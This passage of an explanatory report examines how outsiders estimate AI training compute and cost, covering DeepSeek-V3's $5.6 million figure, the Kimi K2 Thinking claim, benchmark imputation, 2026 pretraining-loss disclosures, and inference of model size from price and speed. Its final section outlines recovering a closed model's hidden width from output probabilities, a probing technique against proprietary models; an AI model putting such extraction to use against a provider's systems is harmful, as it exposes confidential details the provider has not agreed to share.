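| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states that the $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek did not rent the machines, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out, so $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting them would have cost, and no one paid it. The four digits suggest more precision than an assumed price can support. At $1.50 per hour the total would be $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be $8.4 million.

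The chip-hours are more solid. The parameter formula gives the compute for pre-training:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35 percent of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and the chips ran at about 17 percent of that peak. Neither percentage is implausibly high.

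*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) relies less on information from DeepSeek but estimates a similar amount of computing, about 2.5 million chip-hours. It estimates the number of training tokens from the model's size, using a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, just over half the other source's figure, mainly because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

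These checks still depend on trusting DeepSeek. Anyone can verify the model's size, because DeepSeek released it, but Amodei notes that outsiders can't verify the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had understated both the tokens and the chip-hours in proportion, the parameter check would have given the same result. The agreement with the rule of thumb makes a large understatement less likely, but developers don't have to follow that rule.

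The larger problem is that people compared the figure with much broader spending. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. DeepSeek also used models from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours of post-training are too few to include much of the cost of building those models. Yet OODA Loop's *Alibaba-backed Moonshot releases its second AI update in four months* set the $5.6 million for V3 against "the billions spent by OpenAI", comparing one model's final run with a whole company's spending. A fairer comparison would be with GPT-4's final run, which cost very roughly $80 million at rental prices. V3 would still be about 14 times cheaper, but not hundreds of times. It also came out 21 months later, after both chips and training methods had improved.

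Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of the excluded costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a fair criticism of how people used the figure, but DeepSeek itself had stated most of the exclusions.

Other critics pointed to DeepSeek's hardware. Amodei cited reports, which he said might not be true, that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He had earlier called them all H100s, and the essay corrects this to a mix of H100s, H800s and the less powerful H20s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, only about 4 percent of that reported fleet. The different figures answer different questions:

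| What the figure counts | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Final run, at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million |
| Final run plus experiments and failed runs | $7 million to $22 million |
| Purchase of the 2,048 chips used | about $41 million |
| Purchase of all the chips DeepSeek reportedly had | about $1 billion |

The second row applies Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4, which may not suit DeepSeek. The third row uses the average price of $20,000 per chip that Amodei's figures imply. None of the rows includes staff costs. The $1 billion is relevant to whether DeepSeek could afford to compete with American companies, which was Amodei's point, but it doesn't show the $5.6 million was false.

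Other developers publish figures that are just as narrow. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, with no dollar amount. At $2 per hour, that would be $4.2 million. The paper also lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Before that stage, MiniMax had taken an existing model with 46 billion active parameters and trained it on a further 7.5 trillion tokens. By the parameter formula, this took about 63 percent as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. At DeepSeek's efficiency and price, it would have cost about $3.4 million, more than six times the published figure. That estimate excludes the cost of the existing model.

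### The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and the broadcaster CNBC reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the CNBC passage, which attributes the figure to an unnamed source familiar with the matter. The figure was similar to DeepSeek's and also spread, but it came without chip-hours, a price or a list of exclusions.

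Five days after the release, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered questions on Reddit. *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that Yang said the figure "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it. Yang did not call the figure wrong or offer a better one, so his statement is weaker than a denial. But if research and experiments are a major part of the cost, the full development must have cost considerably more than the final run.

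The $4.6 million figure is plausible for a final training run. At $2 per hour, it would pay for 2.3 million chip-hours, about four-fifths of what DeepSeek reported, and Moonshot said it used H800s, as DeepSeek did. It is less clear which training the figure covers. Kimi K2 Thinking is a variant of the Kimi K2 model that Moonshot released in July, so the source could have meant the original training, the further training that produced the variant, or both.

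People repeated the figure without these doubts. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* attributes the $4.6 million to CNBC, leaves out the anonymous source, and notes that it is $1 million less than DeepSeek's reported cost. An article from United Nations University does mention the source, but puts the figure under a heading that says the "compute moat" protecting rich developers is evaporating. Even if the figure is right, it isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a rival would also have to pay for the research that came before the final run.

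### How to turn a remark into a bound

An analyst should start with the speaker's exact words and the question that prompted them, then work out which costs the remark covers. If that is unclear, the safest approach is to calculate what the remark would imply under each reading. If Altman's $100 million covered GPT-4's whole development, including staff, then hardware at 47 to 64 percent of the total would account for at least $47 million to $64 million. Cottier and colleagues' median estimate is that development takes 2.2 times the compute of the final run, which would put the minimum for the final run at about $21 million to $29 million. An analyst who used $100 million as the minimum for that run could be wrong by a factor of four.

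The next step is to check the tense. A statement about a finished, named model can bound estimates of that model's cost. A statement about models still in training is weaker evidence, and a forecast or hypothetical example shouldn't bound the estimate for any model. Forecasts are still useful for seeing what companies plan to spend, as long as nobody later cites them as actual spending.

The analyst then has to convert approximate wording into a range. "More than" gives only a lower bound. Amodei's $100 million "plus or minus factor two or three" means roughly $33 million to $300 million, using the wider factor. "A few" tens of millions suggests $20 million to $50 million, though some speakers would use it for $60 million. If the analyst needs a single number for a calculation, they should keep the range alongside it.

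It also helps to ask who gains from a high or a low number. High costs help a company explain why it needs so much money. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in June 2026 that training costs were driving companies like hers to sell shares to the public. High figures may also discourage new competitors. Low costs suggest skill and efficiency. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking became more popular after the $4.6 million figure appeared. Moonshot has also promoted its efficiency. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said in 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Yang's refusal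 to endorse the $4.6 million figure is more believable because endorsing it would have made Moonshot look good.

An executive's incentives can change from one statement to another. Amodei was arguing that AI companies needed enormous resources when he predicted billion-dollar models, so high numbers helped his case. When he wrote about DeepSeek, a low number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the Chinese rival look less exceptional. That gave him a reason to choose the low end of the range he could honestly report, so an analyst should allow for a cost somewhat above "a few" tens of millions of dollars.

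Finally, the consequences of a false statement for the speaker depend on where it is made. A loose answer on a podcast rarely has consequences. A technical report puts its authors' reputations at risk, particularly when other researchers can examine the released model. Documents for investors carry legal risk. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November 2026 under the Securities Act of 1933. The Act lets investors sue over important false statements in a registration statement once it takes effect. If a filing and an interview cover the same costs but disagree, the filing deserves more weight.

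## How is training compute inferred from benchmark scores?

*Benchmark imputation* estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Analysts can use it even when there is no leak about the model's training and no executive remark about its cost, because they can still test the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and models trained with more compute generally score higher. An analyst can therefore find models with known compute and similar scores, and assume that the model in question used a similar amount.

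Anyone with access to a model can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores, and the developer can hardly prevent it. But a benchmark measures how good the model is, which depends on more than compute.

### Fitting a curve and reading it backwards

Epoch AI describes the procedure on its methods page. The analyst collects scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4. For each benchmark, the analyst fits a curve that gives the typical score at each level of compute. Epoch AI uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Models trained with very little compute score about as well as guessing, models trained with a great deal approach full marks, and scores rise steeply only in between.

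With C for training compute in FLOP, one standard way to write such a curve is:

score = floor + (1 − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log₁₀ C − midpoint)))

The floor is the expected score from guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The midpoint is the logarithm of the compute at which a model scores halfway between the floor and full marks. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with each tenfold increase in compute. Fitting the curve means choosing the midpoint and slope that bring it closest to the known models' scores.

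For the undisclosed model, the analyst has the score and wants the compute, so the formula has to run in reverse:

log₁₀ C = midpoint + ln((score − floor) ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

Take an invented benchmark with a floor of 0.25, a midpoint of 24.5 (a compute of 10^24.5, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and a slope of 1.5 per factor of ten. An undisclosed model scores 85 percent:

(0.85 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 4

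log₁₀ C = 24.5 + ln(4) ÷ 1.5 = 25.42

C ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On H100s at 40 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost about $37 million. If the analyst trusts the score only to within three points (82 to 88 percent), the compute estimate ranges from 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cost from $26 million to $57 million.

The compute estimate becomes far less stable near the top of the curve. A score of 97 percent implies 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a score of 98 percent implies 7.9 × 10²⁶, so one percentage point raises the estimated cost from about $580 million to $1.1 billion. In the middle of the curve, one point changes the estimate by only about 9 percent. Estimates are also unstable for scores just above the guessing floor. An analyst should therefore prefer benchmarks on which the model scores near the middle of the curve, and these change every year as models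 improve.

Mistakes in the benchmark also lower the highest score a model can reach. In its index of model ability, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and the best achievable score counts as one. The correction can be large, since the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its first three tiers. Even a small error rate matters when the model scores well. If the invented benchmark's answer key were wrong on 5 percent of questions, the same 85 percent score would imply 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the original estimate.

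### Combining benchmarks and choosing the comparison models

Real benchmarks often give less precise compute estimates than the invented one. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a five-point error in the score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 2.6. Scores on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, rise by about 17 points, which should make the estimate more precise, but the models also scatter much more widely around that trend.

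A five-point difference in benchmark scores is small enough to come from how the models were tested. Testers word their prompts differently, give models different tools, and allow them different amounts of computation for each answer. A badly tested model will appear to have taken less compute to train than it did.

Using many benchmarks reduces such errors. Suppose three benchmarks imply 1.5 × 10²⁵, 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the errors are multiplicative, it makes sense to average the logarithms, which gives 2.9 × 10²⁵. A plain average would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, since the highest value pulls it up. Epoch AI then cross-validates the results by repeating the calculation with some of the scores held out and checking whether the estimates remain reasonable. This catches an estimate that depends on one odd score, but not an error that all the benchmarks share. If the undisclosed model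 learned from unusually good data, every benchmark will give too high an estimate of its compute, and the estimates may still agree closely.

Epoch AI tries to limit shared errors by choosing comparison models that turn compute into ability about as efficiently as the model whose compute is undisclosed. It compared leading language models of 2024 only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. When it knows something about a developer's hardware, it combines that with the benchmark evidence, as it did for Google's Gemini Ultra.

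The comparison models' "known" compute can be uncertain too. In the data behind its comparison of scores and compute, Epoch AI lists the Chinese model GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer said it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens, but Epoch AI's analyst found no parameter count and used an unsourced outside guess of 200 billion. If the real number were 100 billion, the compute would be half as large. Random errors of this kind tend to make the fitted curve of scores against compute flatter than the true one, and using a flattened curve to infer compute from scores exaggerates the differences in compute between models.

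### The 11 models in Epoch AI's study of China

Epoch AI used this method in early 2025, when it compared how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere. Its database lacked compute figures for several important models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch AI imputed 11 values from benchmark scores. It called these values "more speculative than most other estimates" and did not add them to the dataset it started from. Its notes on the study give none of the 11 values and no error range.

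The study followed the ten models with the most compute at each point in time, then kept the language and multimodal ones. That left 49 models from China and 60 from other countries. Compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in China after late 2021 and 4.8 a year elsewhere. Adding the 11 imputed values did not noticeably change these results.

That is reassuring about the trends but is only weak evidence that the imputed values are accurate. At 4.8 times a year, compute grows almost 60,000-fold in seven years, so a few points that are wrong by a factor of three barely change the slope of the trend line. An error of that size would matter much more to someone estimating what GPT-4o cost.

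Dario Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train gives a separate, rough estimate of its compute. If he meant $20 million to $50 million, that would buy 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at $2 per hour and 40 percent utilization. Anthropic may have used other chips or paid other prices, so the true range is wider. Epoch AI worked from a copy of its database dated 7 January 2025, before Amodei's essay came out later that month.

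### How well does compute predict scores?

Compute predicts scores best within a family of models that share a training recipe. Epoch AI's two examples are GPT-4's coding performance and Llama 3's results on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Benchmark imputation is harder because it compares models from different developers, who use different data and methods.

Epoch AI took its S-shaped curve from an earlier study of its own, Owen's *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites Owen for the finding that scores generally follow such a curve as compute grows. It also cites Owen's point that predictions are especially poor before models reach the steep part of the curve. When every known model still scores close to what guessing would achieve, many different curves fit the data equally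 well.

Single benchmarks cover only a narrow range of ability, so researchers have looked for ways to merge them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a combined measure of ability in their work on "observational scaling laws", which relate compute to performance using models that other people have already trained. Their approach assumes a relationship between compute and performance. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, made no such assumption. They gave each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then fitted all of these at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

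score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65.

The capability numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though the fit used no information about compute. This supports benchmark imputation better than a curve fitted to compute from the start would, because the calculation did not force capability to track compute. The capability numbers also predict individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they account for about 81 percent of the variation on average.

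The remaining variation depends partly on the model family and the type of benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their capability numbers on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Inferring Claude's compute from coding tests alone would therefore tend to overestimate it, while using only image tests would tend to underestimate it. Using a broad set of benchmarks partly cancels out these errors.

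To connect capability to compute, Ho and colleagues used:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is how efficiently the developer uses that compute. They estimated k from three model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, and got an average of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability. Inferring compute from capability magnifies small errors here too. If a capability number is 0.1 too high, the compute estimate is 1.8 times the true value.

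### When equal scores hide unequal compute

The largest source of bias is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods and data that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the comparison models are older than the model being estimated, the estimate will be too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the rate of improvement, all around three- or fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, but their three model families imply rates from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. An analyst who compares a new model with models a year older could easily overestimate its compute by a factor of three to six.

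We can roughly check how much this matters using Ho and colleagues' published numbers. The following figures start from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and convert each model's capability into compute using k = 0.168. The third column assumes that the developer was only as efficient as OpenAI was with GPT-4. The fourth assumes that efficiency improved sixfold each year between GPT-4's release and the model's. These figures are illustrations and are separate from the 11 values that Epoch AI imputed.

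| Model | Capability | Implied FLOP at GPT-4's efficiency | Implied FLOP with sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.66 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

For GPT-4o, the estimates under the two assumptions differ by a factor of eight, far more than any plausible error in its test scores would produce. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the uncorrected estimate is twice the top of the range implied by Amodei's remark, and the corrected estimate is about half the bottom. The uncorrected column also shows more training compute for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI offered as a small and cheap model, than for GPT-4.

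Correcting for average progress can also overcorrect. In the last column, GPT-4.5 has less compute than GPT-4, although it was a larger model and OpenAI's main attempt in those years to improve by scale. A yearly average describes the whole field, and a given developer may have relied much more or much less on compute.

Efficiency doesn't improve steadily with time. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matches two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test called HellaSwag, with roughly a tenth of their compute. This comparison comes from *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment written mostly with Claude, so it deserves some caution. The comment found nothing in the Gopher paper that obviously explains the difference.

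Data may be the reason in many such cases. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly model designs and yearly public text collections from 2019 to 2025. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the Patel of the SemiAnalysis articles.) Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, so the proportions may differ for large models. If data matters this much, an analyst can't judge a model's efficiency from its design or release date. The analyst would need to know about its training data, which developers rarely describe in detail.

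Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also leads to overestimates. The student scores well because of the compute used to train the teacher, and the student's own training run may have used little. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they measured the effect of compute. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer used distillation, though it is reasonable to suspect it when a small model has surprisingly high scores.

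Reinforcement learning after pre-training has become the hardest problem for the method. OpenAI's o3 is a "reasoning" model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. By the formula above, its capability number implies about 82 times as much compute as GPT-4o's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The compute used in that stage belongs in the total, but it would have to be about 80 times that of GPT-4o's entire training for the estimate to be right. The uncorrected estimate of 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have required about 760,000 H100s running for six months, over seven times the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that SemiAnalysis described in mid-2024.

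Reasoning models also spend more compute on each answer, which raises their scores without more training. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, around the time models began improving faster. This makes it hard to correct for any one of them. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, did not show this acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Scores from similar tests might give less inflated estimates of training compute, though a single benchmark is weak evidence for any estimate.

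Finally, test contamination occurs when benchmark questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out, so its score overstates its ability. If this raised the invented model's score from 85 to 90 percent, the compute estimate would roughly double, from 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Newly written questions avoid the problem for a while, but few older models have scores on them, so the analyst has fewer models to compare.

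Each of these biases reverses if it affects the comparison models instead. If many of them are distilled or contaminated, high scores appear to require less compute, and the analyst will underestimate the compute of a model that is neither.

This is why Epoch AI's restriction to similar models helps. If the undisclosed model and the models it is compared with benefited from the same advances in method, the same kinds of data and the same leaked benchmark questions, most of the effect cancels. But the restriction can't remove an advantage that only the undisclosed model has. The models with known compute come largely from developers who publish their methods, and a secretive leading company may be more efficient than any of them, in which case the estimate will still be too high.

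A narrower set of models also leaves fewer points for fitting the curve. Ho and colleagues got a k of 0.12 from the four Llama 3.1 models and 0.20 from Llama 2, and could not explain the difference. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 corresponds to 4.1 times the compute if k is 0.12 and 2.3 times if k is 0.20. The analyst has to choose between a large set of dissimilar models and a small set of similar ones, and either choice can shift the estimate by a factor of two or more.

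### What the pretraining-loss figures of 2026 add

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much of the leading models' progress came from pre-training, the phase that traditionally uses most of the compute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published perplexity measurements going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

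*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. For example, after the words "I really like", the model assigns some probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in a text. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result because the loss is measured on the model as it was after pre-training.

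OpenAI measured 13 models on a sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, it fell as much in under six months as in the previous three years.

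Benchmark scores can rise without larger pre-training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pre-training, with GPT-4.5 as the exception because of its size. Benchmark scores rose greatly over those years, and an analyst who attributed the rise to larger pre-training runs would have been wrong about most of OpenAI's models.

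The mismatch reversed after February 2026. The loss began to fall much faster, but two indexes of model ability, including Epoch AI's, showed no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a note that received less review than METR's usual research, its researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which affects test scores but not the loss. If OpenAI did greatly increase its pre-training compute in 2026, scores alone would have given little sign of it, and imputed values for its newest models could be too low.

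Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from compute, because the published chart shows dates but not FLOP. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on METR's analysis, offers an ordinary explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and, within a few months, applied two years of accumulated research along with spare computing capacity. This would explain the flat stretch and the sudden drop, and would mean that loss had followed compute fairly closely after all. But the explanation involves both extra compute and better methods, and the loss figures don't show how much each contributed.

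The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz mentions that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and critics have objected that recent models train on more code than older ones.

Evidence from open models suggests that the choice of code is not a serious problem. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the log-perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The results barely depended on the type of text. At a fixed log-perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale.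 The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of the recent gains in scores are not matched by improvements in the pre-trained model. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

Anthropic replied to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which he considers a drawback if developers want to use loss as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. If they did, benchmark scores would become an even poorer guide to pre-training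 compute.

Performance still rises with compute when everything else stays the same, as the Llama families show, but other things change over time. Epoch AI reports that the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that ability has risen steadily since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Two quantities that both grow every year will look closely related even when something else, such as better training methods, causes much of the rise. For a model from 2023, an analyst with well-chosen comparison models could reasonably expect benchmark imputation to come within a small multiple of the true compute. For a reasoning model from 2026, the estimate could be too high or too low by more than a factor of ten.

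Pre-training loss, unlike test scores, is unaffected by later training, but outsiders can rarely use it to estimate a closed model's compute. Calculating it requires access to the pre-trained model's probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely give. Converting it to compute would also require knowing how efficient the developer's pre-training was, so the problem of algorithmic progress would remain.

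### Why imputed values can't test the link between compute and scores

Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude imputed values from any study of how benchmark scores relate to compute. Its database has a field that records how it estimated each model's compute, so users can filter these values out.

A study of how well compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular if it included compute figures inferred from those scores. A model with inferred compute sits on or very near the fitted curve because the analyst used the curve to estimate its compute. Suppose a researcher has ten models with measured compute, scattered around a curve, and adds ten more whose compute was inferred from that curve. The average squared error falls by half, and compute appears to predict scores much better, although the researcher has learned nothing new.

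The problem is even worse for studies of efficiency. To estimate the compute used for leading 2024 models, Epoch AI assumed that their developers were about as efficient as Meta was with Llama 3. Anyone who then used those estimates to compare OpenAI's efficiency with Meta's would find the two about equal, whatever the truth, because any real advantage would already have been counted as extra FLOP.

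The study of China measured how compute grew over time, so adding the 11 imputed values did not make it circular in this way. But when models improve because of better methods, imputation counts part of that improvement as growth in compute. The effect was small here because the imputed values covered at most about a tenth of the 109 models in the final comparison. It would grow if developers kept withholding figures and analysts estimated more of them from benchmark scores.

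## What do a model's price, speed and outputs reveal about its compute?

Benchmark imputation estimates a model's compute directly from its ability. Another approach estimates the model's size first, because the parameter formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens) requires it. Paying users of a closed model can see the price per token, measure how fast tokens arrive, and study the answers. These give clues to the model's size, but not to the number of training tokens.

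### Why larger models are slower and cost more to run

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the limits that this sets. If one chip runs a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the time per token is the larger of these two:

reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

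arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ peak speed

Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip reads its memory, and batch size is the number of requests it handles at once. Spreading the model over several chips divides both times, but the chips have to exchange results in every layer, which adds a delay that grows with the number of chips.

If Meta's Llama 3 70B runs with two bytes per parameter on eight H100s that each read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, reading the parameters takes 5.2 milliseconds. By Erdil's approximation, communication adds 1.2 milliseconds, which allows about 156 tokens per second. Speed peaks at about 236 tokens per second with 26 chips, and adding more chips slows the model down. The fastest commercial service Erdil found on Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens per second.

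An outsider has to infer a model's size from its speed without knowing how the company runs it. With the same number of layers, 150 tokens per second implies 74 billion parameters on eight chips but 176 billion on 26. Both figures double if the company stores each parameter in one byte instead of two.

Price also depends on batch size, because each read of the parameters serves every request in the batch. On an H100 with two-byte parameters, the cost per token keeps falling until the batch reaches about 295 requests. Handling only 30 at a time costs about ten times as much per token.

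The developer's profit margin is also unknown. A price of $10 per million tokens implies a cost of $5 at a 50 percent margin and $2 at an 80 percent margin, and the implied model size changes by about the same factor of 2.5. Even specialists find these costs hard to estimate. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what it cost OpenAI to run GPT-5 and raised the estimate five weeks later because of new information.

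Price and speed are also harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, because they depend on both active and total parameters. Each token uses only the active parameters, but the tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chips read most of the model.

### The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known estimates of this kind date from December 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used the following prices and speeds:

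| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 | not estimated |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100–150 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion |

Erdil modeled scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also depends on the leaked size of GPT-4, so any error in the leak would make it wrong too.

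The Claude estimate is weaker. Erdil thought a very well-optimized service might run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. He estimated that Sonnet was much smaller because he assumed Anthropic charged a large markup, and because Sonnet hardly slowed down on long texts.

The 200 billion figure for GPT-4o counts total parameters, but people can easily mistake it for the number of active parameters. If GPT-4o has the same ratio of active to total parameters as the GPT-4 leak gives for GPT-4, only about 31 billion would be active. Using 200 billion in the parameter formula would then overestimate compute more than sixfold.

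Comparisons across generations are harder because the chips change too. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, GPT-5 launched at $10 per million output tokens and 122 tokens per second, about the same as GPT-4o. That could mean the two models are similar in size, or that GPT-5 is larger and ran on newer hardware.

Speed also depends on the length of the prompt. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* measured how long models take to produce their first token. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 77 percent longer than GPT-6 Sol on prompts of about 50,000 tokens, but 13 percent less time on prompts of about 850,000. An analyst who tested only one length could conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol was larger or smaller than GPT-6 Sol, depending on the length. Epoch AI drew conclusions about how the models process long texts, not about their size. It also found that some timings were noisy,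 probably because of queues and routing.

### Measuring a model's width from its output probabilities

Some services give users the probabilities behind each token as well as the text, and these can reveal the model's width, or hidden dimension, exactly. Before choosing each token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and the width is the length of that list. The last layer turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Because all those scores come from a few thousand numbers, they can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. An outsider who collects enough sets of scores can count these ways and so learn the width.

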